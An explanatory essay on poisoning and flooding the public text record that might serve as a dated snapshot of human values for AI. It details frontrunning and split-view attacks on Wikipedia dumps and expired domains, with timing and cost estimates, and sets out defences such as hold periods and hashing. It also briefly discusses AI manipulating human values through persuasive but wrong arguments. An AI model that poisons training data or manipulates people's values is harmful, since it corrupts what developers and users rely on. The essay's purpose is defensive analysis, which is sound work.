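# Flooding and poisoning the public text record before an AI training-data cutoff

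## What a text snapshot of human values is and how it can be tampered with

A text snapshot is a fixed copy of public text, kept as evidence of what people value. It includes no text added after a stated date, called the cutoff. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on what people want. Once AI is powerful enough to change what people want, a system that keeps learning from them may end up serving wishes that an AI gave them. The system, or the people overseeing it, could check its guidance against a copy of the record from before that point.

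Public text is the most likely material for a snapshot of human values because there is a great deal of it and much of it carries a date. But anyone with a website can add to it, and people who expect the record to guide powerful AI systems have a reason to write text just to influence those systems. Whoever takes the snapshot has to work out how much of the text was written for that purpose.

### Where the proposal comes from

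Nobody named below proposes exactly this. The snapshot idea is a composite, and some of its sources would object to the freezing.

The clearest account of the worry about corrupted values is in two short posts by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI risk. LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* index dates them to 13 and 16 December 2018. Dai compares human values to a machine-learning system that gives sensible answers on familiar inputs and erratic ones elsewhere. Even a well-meaning AI could push people into unfamiliar situations, by giving them power faster than their moral thinking can keep up or by producing arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people could also deliberately use their AIs to corrupt someone's values. These attackers would have an advantage, because it is easy to test whether a person has adopted the value you wanted and much harder to teach an AI to tell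 manipulation from useful information.

As a remedy, he suggests an AI whose final goal refers to what idealised humans would conclude, for example emulated people living in a safe and familiar virtual setting. In the meantime, the AI would learn from actual people. If those people became corrupted, a capable enough AI could stop depending on them and go back to the final goal. A frozen body of text is a crude substitute for the idealised people. Although later persuasion can't change the text, the AI can't ask it follow-up questions.

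In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should learn human preferences from human behaviour while staying uncertain about what those preferences are. He considers the written record a vast source of evidence about that behaviour, since so much of it describes people doing things and other people reacting. Machines built to Russell's design would keep learning, so his argument is a reason to learn from the written record but not to freeze it at a cutoff date.

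Leike (2023) proposes a more engineered version in *A proposal for importing society's values*, published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, while he was working on alignment at OpenAI. He starts from citizens' assemblies, in which a small random group studies and debates a contested question. A reasonably representative assembly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too much to hold one for each of the millions of value questions an AI has to handle. Leike would instead hire people from varied backgrounds, record them deliberating with AI assistance, and train a language model to imitate each participant given a page or two about that person's life. The model could then simulate assemblies on new questions, with a voting rule to combine the results. He wants the recordings redone as people change their minds, and accepts that moral progress would then move at human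 speed. Each round of recordings is in effect a small, dated snapshot of the values of people the organiser has met.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest experiment with dated text. The team gathered 38 gigabytes of writing from 1221 to 2022 and, for each of nine centuries, further trained two sizes of the Llama 3 language model on that century's text. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using conversations chosen to reflect no particular period or moral preference. The resulting models stand in for people of each century, and the team scores their answers to moral questions on 19 dimensions. The team also analysed the texts themselves and found that religious content peaked in the 16th century and dropped sharply after the 17th. So dated text carries some trace of its period's concerns, though what printers chose to print could account for part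 of that pattern.

Qiu and colleagues want AI to learn how moral views improve rather than freeze them, because a model fixed on present values could entrench present mistakes. Their example of past progress is the abolition of slavery. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise a related objection based on humanity's poor moral track record. The essay *AI models inherently alter "human values"* imagines a viewer, Gail, whose video recommender sticks to the interests she had before she ever opened YouTube: archery, ukulele covers and DIY crafts. The recommender can't manipulate Gail's tastes, but it also ignores any new ones she develops without manipulation.

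This objection seems decisive against treating a snapshot as law, but it is much weaker against using one as a baseline, where a gap between the old record and present opinion leads someone to ask how the change came about. A baseline still requires a record that nobody has tampered with.

### Three ways text can guide an AI

The most diffuse use is as pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The model picks up attitudes along with grammar and facts, even though nobody labels passages as being about values. There is now evidence that such text can affect a model's conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment.

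Developers can also choose a smaller set of documents to train on, as *ProgressGym* did with each century's books and as Leike would do with recorded deliberations. Each document, including any planted one, then has more influence on the model, but people can read through a set that small.

The text can instead stay outside the model as a reference that the model or a human reviewer consults when judging conduct. Companies already do this with short documents of their own. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an OpenAI method in which staff write a specification of desired values and behaviours, show it to a reasoning model, and have the model think through prompts from moral grey areas. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, treats Claude's constitution and its equivalents at other labs as the documents that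 steer today's strongest models. A snapshot used this way would be a searchable archive kept alongside such a document.

Law could serve as the reference for human values instead of a text snapshot. *Learning societal values from law*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that democratic law-making is already a widely accepted way to elicit people's values, combine them and keep the result up to date. Statutes would also be harder to flood than the web, since a legislature controls what is added to them. But they cover rather little of daily life, and much of what people care about never becomes a bill.

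### From web page to model

Take one page: a retired nurse's blog post on whether grown children owe their parents care.

Once she publishes the post, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches) may find it. Whether it does depends a good deal on who links to her and whether her host allows crawlers. Many training datasets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in periodic crawls. The archive keeps the post as it stood when the crawler visited, so if she softens a paragraph the next day, that copy does not change.

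Dataset builders then strip out menus and adverts and remove duplicates, using software that compares documents by the word sequences they share and keeps one of any two that are nearly identical. If twenty other sites had copied the nurse's post word for word, this step would remove most of the copies. The builders then apply filters. Some are simple rules about language, length or banned sites, and others are small models that score how closely a text resembles writing the builders consider good. These filters may well reject a rambling personal post but keep a polished press release. The survival rate is the share of published pages that get through crawling, duplicate removal and filtering, and any estimate of how much planted text reaches a model depends on it.

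If the post survives, it enters pretraining. The model predicts the text one fragment at a time, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Builders often show the model favoured sources several times, so a page's influence depends on the training mix as well as on whether the page survives. Models memorise some passages, but usually nobody can find the nurse's post by inspecting a finished model.

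The last stage is post-training, which uses sample answers, ratings and documents like the ones above to turn the pretrained model into an assistant with chosen behaviour. It can mask whatever the nurse contributed. Leike observes that anyone can in principle influence pretraining by posting online, but with no assurance that the influence will survive post-training. He also expects harmful stereotypes from pretraining to take a lot of work to overcome. Post-training may therefore suppress an honest writer's influence yet fail to remove a planted attitude, so testing the finished assistant is an uncertain way to find out what was in the corpus.

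A snapshot meant as an archive can consist of the raw crawl, without any filtering. Keeping the raw crawl alongside the cleaned version is safer, because filters improve and nobody can run a better one on deleted text.

Retrieval is separate from training. Many chatbots fetch live web pages and use them to write their answers. If a chatbot cites the nurse's post, that may mean only that a search engine ranked it well, so a planted claim in a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about training data. When she deletes the post, it is no longer available for retrieval, but a model that trained on it keeps whatever it learned until the developer retrains or replaces the model. An archive used as a reference works much like retrieval, but its contents are fixed, which gives defenders a large advantage because an auditor can search the same pages that the model searches.

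### Where tampering enters

Flooding is publishing large amounts of coordinated text so that it makes up more of the record than the number of people behind it warrants. The text enters at publication and must pass every later stage. Duplicate removal eliminates most word-for-word copies, which gives flooders a reason to vary the wording. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, calls mass-publishing narratives online so that language models repeat them "LLM grooming". The best-known example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of news-copying sites.

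*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) names two other attacks. Frontrunning poisoning enters at the crawl. An attacker changes editable text just before a predictable capture, so that the change is copied before anyone reverts it. Wikipedia is the obvious target because its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a badly timed edit would be gone before the copy was made. Split-view poisoning enters between indexing and download. An attacker changes what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, so that later downloaders get different content from what the builders indexed.

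Whether a snapshot is vulnerable to split-view poisoning or frontrunning depends on how its maker stores it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between datasets that publish a list of addresses, leaving each user to fetch the content, and datasets that publish stored copies. Split-view poisoning works on the lists, because the content can change between listing and download. Common Crawl and Wikipedia both distribute stored copies, which removes that gap, but they remain open to frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before it is captured. A successful edit stays in the stored copy permanently, because a moderator who repairs the live page can't repair the copy.

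A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists, so a few pages can dominate it. A void can exist without an attack, but it makes an attack more effective. Suppose someone publishes 5,000 pages and 500 of them survive in the snapshot. Those 500 would be 0.005 per cent of the text on capital punishment, which has perhaps ten million genuine pages, but 91 per cent of the text on a question that only 50 genuine pages discuss. Topics with so little text are the greater worry for this proposal, because powerful AI will raise moral questions that hardly anyone has written about yet.

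### Who would tilt the record, and how far it leans already

States have the clearest motive, because a government would like future assistants to describe its borders and wars in its own terms. Some already pay for publishing operations that could be used to get text into a web crawl. Companies have years of practice at writing pages for search engines, and a firm that sells meat, opioids or AI models has a stake in what those assistants present as normal. Movements may be the hardest to classify. Ten thousand sincere people who agree to write about abortion or animal farming before a cutoff are doing something close to ordinary advocacy, and it isn't obvious when their campaign becomes flooding. The definition depends on whether the amount of text is out of proportion to the number of people who hold the view, so applying it requires a rough estimate of that number.

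Public text is a poor guide to how many people hold a view, even when nobody interferes. Pew Research Center (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 per cent of all tweets by American adults. Suppose 60 per cent of that tenth hold some view, against 30 per cent of everyone else, and that people within each group write equally often. Then only 33 per cent of the people hold the view, but they write 54 per cent of the tweets.

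The general rule is short. Let person i write n pages and hold a value to degree v. Then

average over pages − average over people = Cov(n, v) / mean(n)

where Cov(n, v), the covariance, measures how far writing a lot and holding the value go together. If heavy writers think like everyone else, the gap is zero however lopsided the writing is. Flooding works by raising n for people with one particular v, so a flood and an honest imbalance move the average in the same way. A snapshot-taker who sees only the pages can't tell the two apart from the average alone.

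The formula also leaves out everyone for whom n is zero, no matter how much text is collected. Leike points out that some people dislike posting and others are uneasy about stating their opinions openly online.

A ​snapshot also leans toward texts that are easy to collect. The *ProgressGym* corpus is meant to cover a millennium of human values, but 99.94 per cent of it is in English. It combines the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg, a collection of early English printed books and the Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts. The Pile of Law supplies about 96 per cent of the documents and 69 per cent of the characters, calculated from the document counts and average lengths that Qiu and colleagues report.

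The term "human values" is also loosely defined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define "values" and use "preferences" instead. Text records what people were willing to state in front of some audience. A complaint, a sermon and a product review are all evidence of what someone cares about, but each is evidence of something different. Whoever takes a snapshot has to decide which kinds of text count before checking whether any of it is fake.

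## Choosing the cutoff date and timing the capture

The snapshot-taker also has to choose a cutoff date, which can be in the past or the future. A future date leaves time to ask websites for permission, run a purpose-built crawl and look for writing from groups that existing archives cover badly. But preparation on that scale is hard to keep quiet, and a widely known date gives organised groups a deadline to publish by, much as the closing date for public comments on a regulation does.

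Nobody can now add to the text written in 2021. Probably few people tried to influence a past cutoff in advance, because they would have had to foresee it, or at least guess that public text would one day guide AI systems. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper, although such an attack could easily go unnoticed. A past date excludes only what people write with the snapshot in mind, so the earlier text still includes plenty of propaganda and marketing aimed at human readers.

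Keeping a future cutoff date secret gives less protection than it seems to. If a campaign puts 50,000 pages on its own websites and leaves them there, any later snapshot can pick them up, so the campaign doesn't need to know the date. Secrecy helps against changes that somebody will soon undo, such as vandalism on Wikipedia. An organiser who wants recent text does better to collect it first and announce the cutoff afterwards, when the date has already passed.

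The main drawback of a past date is that it misses later moral change. American text from 2008 would show much less support for same-sex marriage than American text from 2022. The choice of date can therefore bias the record without any tampering, and someone who preferred the older attitudes could argue for the older date on technical grounds. That is harder if the organiser publishes the rule for choosing the date before anyone compares the records from the candidate dates. A past cutoff also leaves out most of what people have written about living with capable AI.

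### How much of the web AI has written

The obvious rule is to set the cutoff before AI-written text became common. Plenty of people ask a chatbot to tidy up an opinion they really hold, so an AI-written page isn't necessarily planted. But some of its wording and emphasis still comes from a model and reflects the attitudes its developer trained it to express in post-training. A snapshot with a lot of such text would partly record the choices of AI companies, though it is meant to predate AI's influence on what people value.

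The best measurement so far comes from Pew Research Center. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl releases between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through Open Pangram, a model that scores text for signs of AI authorship. It flagged 10 per cent of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. The share differs a lot by type of website, as these percentages of flagged pages show:

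| Crawls from | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2021 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| First half of 2022 | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| First half of 2023 | 1.63 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| First half of 2024 | 3.76 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.42 |
| First half of 2025 | 5.48 | 2.89 | 0.95 | 1.62 |
| First half of 2026 | 9.35 | 4.59 | 1.03 | 0.76 |

Most of the roughly 1 per cent detected before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is probably detector error. The .gov figures are based on very few pages. The 0.76 per cent for 2026, for example, is five of the 669 pages sampled.

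The 10 per cent figure is low because a crawl mixes new pages with old ones. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share in July 2026 was 35 per cent. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a crawl carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. But Pew also cites a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, which used Internet Archive copies and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35 per cent of newly published websites.

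Graphite, a search-marketing firm, gets a higher figure than Pew with a different detector. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports Graphite's count of 65,000 web addresses, in which AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and then stayed roughly level with them. An update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, puts the AI share at 50.9 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite counts only articles while Pew counts pages of every kind, which may explain part of the gap. Both firms' figures are far below the 90 per cent by 2026 estimated in a 2022 Europol report, which Axios cites.

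For choosing a cutoff, AI's share of new pages matters more than its share of the whole web. The reason to prefer a 2026 cutoff to a 2022 one is the writing in between, and AI wrote or helped write about a third to a half of that. Waiting also makes the whole record worse, because AI's share of all pages keeps rising as new pages are added, even if its share of new articles has levelled off near half.

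Filtering out AI-written pages only partly solves the problem. The Pew team also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96 per cent of them. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. That is good enough for tracking a trend but rather poor for deciding whether to discard a particular person's page.

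All this favours a cutoff before 30 November 2022. An organiser could allow a later date for universities and governments, whose pages are still nearly free of AI text by this measure, but those institutions would then supply most of the recent moral opinion in the record. It seems better to keep two snapshots, one from before ChatGPT and one much later, and never merge them. Where they differ, a reviewer can ask whether people changed their minds or something else changed the text.

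### Holding to a past date

If the organiser chooses October 2022 as the cutoff, the safest source is a copy made that month. Publication dates on live pages are a poor substitute, because most pages have none and a site's owner can enter any date. An attacker could post a page in 2026 and date it 2022.

Anyone who relies on old copies is limited to what archivists collected at the time. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 but includes only publicly accessible pages, so Pew Research Center expects it to underrepresent sites with paywalls or logins. Nobody can fill those gaps later. Old copies also disappear. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, deletes its bulk copies after about six months, according to the description of *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* (2017), a research archive. That archive preserves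 the edit records of seven language editions so that others can repeat studies that used them.

Wikipedia is easier to recover than most of the web because it keeps earlier versions of its articles. A curator can rebuild most articles as they stood at a chosen minute in 2022, but not those that administrators have since deleted. The curator can also see later edits, so if somebody undid a change an hour after the cutoff, the curator can leave that change out.

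### Why Wikipedia's snapshots were predictable

That hindsight is valuable against frontrunning poisoning, whose success depends on how well an attacker can predict the moment of capture.

Wikimedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live encyclopedia and instead publishes bulk copies called dumps. When Carlini and colleagues studied them, dumps of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran side by side, each working through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole run took nearly a day at a pace that hardly varied from one dump to the next, and Wikimedia published live progress reports. An article's place in the previous run was therefore a good guide to the next one:

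predicted capture time = start of this dump + (capture time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

Wikimedia didn't publish the capture time of each article, but an attacker could estimate it from the dump. The capture happened between the last edit that appears in the dump and the first that doesn't. Neighbouring articles in the queue narrow the range further. Carlini and colleagues could place past captures to within 27 minutes on average. Their forecasts for the next dump were mostly within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed. Adding the two errors, they assume an attacker could predict the true capture time to within an hour on average.

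A timing error of an hour matters only if someone reverts the edit within that hour. To measure how often that happens, the team examined edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the wording of editors' comments. About 32 per cent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The team assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, so their method underestimates how long vandalism lasted when the reversion was aimed at an earlier edit.

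### The odds that an edit survives

An attacker who edits too early gives moderators time to undo the change, and one who edits too late misses the dump. Carlini and colleagues put both risks in one formula. Let a be how long after the predicted capture time the attacker makes each edit (a negative number means earlier). The share of edits that reach the dump is then at least

A(a) = average over all articles i of [1 − R_i(a)] × [1 − L_i(a)]

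R_i(a) is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the latest time at which the capture could have happened. L_i(a) is 1 if the edit comes after the earliest possible capture time, and 0 otherwise. Both brackets make the estimate conservative, because the formula counts an edit only if it was certainly early enough, and then only in proportion to its chance of lasting until the capture was certainly over. For example, if one edit in five is certainly early enough for some value of a, and 32 per cent of those last, the result is 0.2 × 0.32, or 6.4 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the best value of a in the real data gave 6.5 per cent.

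Carlini and colleagues don't expect an attacker to corrupt 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia, though people often read the figure that way. They made no edits, for ethical reasons, and they say that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would keep a real attacker well below it. They also picked the best value of a with hindsight. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker who kept restoring the edit would do better.

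The 6.5 per cent figure is more useful as the rough odds that a single edit gets into the dump. Someone who wants to influence a record of values does not need to edit millions of articles. If they made one edit to each of 40 articles on subjects such as euthanasia, animal farming and capital punishment, 2.6 of the edits would get in on average, and the chance of at least one getting in would be 93 per cent if the outcomes are independent. The odds are probably lower for well-known controversies, because more editors watch those articles. They are better for an obscure article on a moral question that few people have considered.

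Smaller language editions are often more exposed. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates run from 0.95 per cent to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. A small edition takes less time to copy, and its dumps run at a steadier pace, so the timing is easier to predict. The low estimates may understate the risk. When an edition has few edits, it is hard to tell when each capture happened, and the cautious formula then returns a very small number whether or not the edition is safe. They give Slovak and Slovenian as examples.

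This would affect a multilingual snapshot more than an English one, because multilingual training sets tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The languages with the least other text to offset a bad article often also have the fewest moderators to catch it.

### Random order and hold periods

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, and both work by making the attacker keep a change in place for longer.

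Under the first, Wikimedia would copy articles in random order over a long period. An attacker who can't tell when an article's turn will come has to keep the edit alive throughout. The average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia was 2.5 hours, so if the copying takes 24 hours the defence protects about

1 − 2.5/24 = 0.896

or roughly 90 per cent of articles. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use a supply of fake accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

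Protection varies widely around the average, depending on how long an edit survives. Suppose the attacker makes an edit just as the 24-hour run begins. If a moderator removes it after five minutes, the chance that the dump has already copied the article is about 1 in 290. If the edit lasts 12 hours, the chance is one half, and if it lasts more than a day, the dump is certain to include it. Random order therefore protects closely watched articles almost completely but doesn't protect neglected ones.

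The second defence is a hold period. The curator freezes a copy, waits while moderators keep checking the live site, and applies their corrections to the frozen copy before releasing it. The curator should accept corrections only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the hold to remove honest text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors revert in time from 50 to 90 per cent.

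A hold period works even better for a snapshot of values than for ordinary training data. A company training its next model wants fresh text, whereas an archive meant to last for decades loses very little by waiting a year before release. A past cutoff needs no further wait. For example, anyone who rebuilds Wikipedia as of October 2022 can now draw on four years of corrections.

### What Wikimedia has changed since

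Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness, who acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system, apparently for other reasons.

In January 2026 Wikimedia released a new export, ended the mid-month run and marked several of the old text files as deprecated. It recorded the decision on its public task tracker, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Wikimedia says it prefers the new files because they are more stable. The task doesn't mention random order or a hold period, and the schedule is still easy to predict. According to a reply in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*, dumps used to start on the 1st and the 20th but now start only on the 1st.

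The new export captures pages differently. It draws on a table that holds the current revision of every page on every wiki and that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. Carlini and colleagues measured programs working through articles one at a time, so their 6.5 per cent doesn't carry over to the new files, where the true figure could be lower or higher. If the daily update runs on a fixed schedule, an attacker has to learn a single update time instead of millions of separate capture times.

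Wikimedia also has no plan to remove the older system's "pages-articles" file. Someone taking a snapshot would be most likely to download this file because it contains the current text of articles. The weakness that Carlini and colleagues described may well still apply to it.

A curator can add a hold period without Wikimedia's help. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* include a monthly edit history that marks reverted revisions and the revisions that reverted them. The curator can download a dump, wait for a later release of the history, and replace any revision that a trusted editor has since undone. Someone should check a sample by hand, because users on Wikimedia Phabricator have listed faults in the new full-text history, including duplicate rows for the same revision.

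### Common Crawl has no moderators

Most of a text snapshot would come from the wider web, where the timing problem looks different. Carlini and colleagues refer readers to Appendix A for a discussion of how similar weaknesses might affect Common Crawl, but in the 2024 revision that appendix contains only notes on how they recognised reversions. Their main text discusses the problem briefly and is pessimistic, because no trusted earlier copy of the web exists to compare a crawl with, nobody has the job of spotting malicious changes, and a page can change completely between two crawls for innocent reasons.

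Someone who owns a website doesn't need to predict when the crawler will arrive, because they can leave the text up until it does. Timing matters mainly on pages that other people control, such as small wikis, forums and comment sections. A curator can imitate a hold period for those pages by keeping only text that appears in two crawls several months apart. This would remove most short-lived vandalism, but it would also remove every legitimate page that the crawler didn't revisit.

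Carlini and colleagues also suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many sites. This makes sense for captions but would backfire for opinions, because a flood puts the same message on many websites.

### Edits and floods that nobody reverts

The fivefold improvement from a one-day hold has a catch in its denominator. Carlini and colleagues worked from edits that somebody eventually reverted, so their percentages leave out bad edits that nobody ever caught. Let u be the share of bad edits that nobody will ever revert, and let r be the share of the others that moderators revert within the hold period. The share that survives is

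u + (1 − u)(1 − r)

Suppose u is 20 per cent. With a five-minute window, r is 50 per cent and 60 per cent of bad edits survive. Holding for a day raises r to 90 per cent and cuts the share that survives by about half, to 28 per cent. Even an endless hold would leave 20 per cent of bad edits in the record.

A patient attacker can raise u. Carlini and colleagues warn of gradual changes that look valid to a human reviewer. In an article on assisted dying, one edit might replace "opponents argue" with "critics claim". Another, a month later, might add a properly sourced paragraph about abuses in one country, and a third might cut a quotation for length. Each edit is defensible, so a moderator who reviews them one at a time has no reason to undo any. Governments can sustain such a campaign. In February 2026 The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper, ran the headline "Global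 powers see Wikipedia as fundamental target for manipulation". A curator is more likely to notice the campaign by comparing versions of an article several years apart than by watching the latest edits.

Flooding is the extreme case. The campaign owns the websites that host the pages, so no moderator can remove them, and most of them may break no rule. In that case u is 100 per cent, and the same share survives however long the curator waits.

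## Checking that the collected text is the text that was indexed

A campaign can buy expired domains whose pages datasets already list, instead of building new websites to carry its text. Anyone who downloads those pages later gets the new owner's content, which is the split-view poisoning described earlier.

The attack works only on datasets that list addresses instead of supplying copies, and many maintainers have no practical alternative to a list. LAION-5B, for example, covers about five billion captioned images, and sharing copies would mean storing and sending several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy are also reasons not to distribute other people's pictures. The maintainers therefore publish each image's address with its caption, and every user downloads the images again, sometimes years later.

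The holder of a domain, the part of a web address such as example.org, leases it for a short term and must keep paying to renew it. If the holder forgets, dies or goes out of business, anyone can buy the domain and put whatever they like at its old addresses. The buyer also inherits the old site's reputation, which attackers have already exploited with the lapsed domains of defunct banks. A quality filter that favours established domains would be just as easy to fool.

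### What sixty dollars buys

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, once in May 2022 and again in August. They called a domain expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then worked out how much of each dataset someone could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains that were for sale. The May 2024 revision of their paper adds three newer datasets. These are some of the results in its table:

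| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains (%) | Buyable for $1,000 (%, at least) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51 | 0.61 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48 | 0.32 |

In the table, $1,000 buys between 0.01 and 0.61 per cent of each dataset across all 13 datasets, but the text of the same revision gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent.

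A buyer can start with the domains that host the most images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but a new one can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the team was writing the paper. They checked it that day and found that $1,000 would buy expired domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so the domains they indexed first had time to lapse.

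A poisoned list does harm only if people still download from it. To count downloads, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every request and kept a log. They counted a network address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the listed images under their control, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for images in the dataset. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They give the period as twelve months in one place and six in another, but their monthly rates add up to at least 82 downloads, which fits twelve better.

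The team also tested whether such small amounts of data matter. In their own copy of LAION-400M they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. They replaced only images on domains that $1,000 could buy and left the captions unchanged, since a domain's new owner can't edit them. The model gave the targeted picture the wrong label they had chosen in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they got a picture of their choice flagged as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

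Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed. In CC3M they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every image request with an advert. In LAION-400M they found nothing malicious, but about 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one altered image by August 2022, and they checked only a few thousand of these.

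### What carries over to text

These are mostly image datasets, so the 60 per cent success rate can't be used to predict how a language model responds to planted text. A later section covers other researchers' direct tests of that. The problem of lapsed domains still applies to text, because pages and images are hosted on the same domains. A new owner would have more control over text than over an image dataset, where the captions are fixed in the index. Someone who buys the domain of a dead web forum can rewrite everything on its pages.

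Text corpora built from Common Crawl's stored copies avoid the problem. It returns when someone takes a snapshot by downloading pages from a list of addresses, such as the sources cited in Wikipedia articles or a directory of local newspapers. If the list had 50 million addresses and domains cost about as much per page as they did per image, $60 a year would buy control of about 5,000 pages. The buyer could also choose domains by subject, for example buying those of closed hospice charities to influence the record on assisted dying.

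Reading a random sample is a poor way to find those pages. If a share p of the pages has changed, a sample of n pages includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.01 per cent of the pages have been substituted, a reader has to check about 30,000 pages at random for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and still has to recognise it as a substitute. It is quicker to look up which domains have changed hands since the maintainer compiled the list and read the pages from those domains first.

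### Checking a download with hashes

A cryptographic hash makes the check automatic. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. With a good one, such as SHA-256, changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make a second file that produces the same string as the first. When the maintainer first fetches page i, with content x_i, they compute the hash H(x_i) and publish it next to the address. A downloader who later receives content y_i from that address keeps it only if

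H(y_i) = H(x_i)

and otherwise throws it away.

The maintainer has to compute the hash at the first fetch. If COYO-700M's maintainers had fetched the images again on release day and hashed those copies, they could have recorded a new domain owner's pictures as the originals. The hash also has to cover the content itself. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's address and caption, which can't be used to detect a changed image.

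Images changed for innocent reasons also fail the check. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original. Website owners often resize, crop and re-encode pictures, so strict checking would have discarded 62 per cent of the images still online.

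Web pages would probably do worse, because adverts and comment counts change from one visit to the next. Hashing only the main text would help, as long as the maintainer and the downloader extract it with the same version of the same software.

A looser comparison would keep more of the data. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, but an attacker can design a harmful picture that passes the check. A similar check for text would accept any page that shares most of its word sequences with the original. That is a bad rule for moral writing, because inserting "not" into the key sentence of a 500-word essay can reverse its meaning while leaving 492 of its 496 five-word sequences intact.

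A snapshot-taker can avoid this trade-off by storing the text itself and hashing the stored copy. Later changes to the online page then don't matter, and anyone can use the hash to check that the stored copy hasn't changed.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But hashes only help if downloaders check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, yet the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. The three datasets from 2023 came out after the first version of the paper and still have no hashes.

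### Proving that everyone has the same corpus

Hashes from a maintainer are only as trustworthy as the maintainer. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could publish one list of addresses and hashes and send a different list, with matching hashes, to a single AI company. Carlini and colleagues suggest borrowing certificate transparency, a solution from web security. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites enter them in public logs, so a forger can't easily show a false certificate to one victim and hide it from everyone else.

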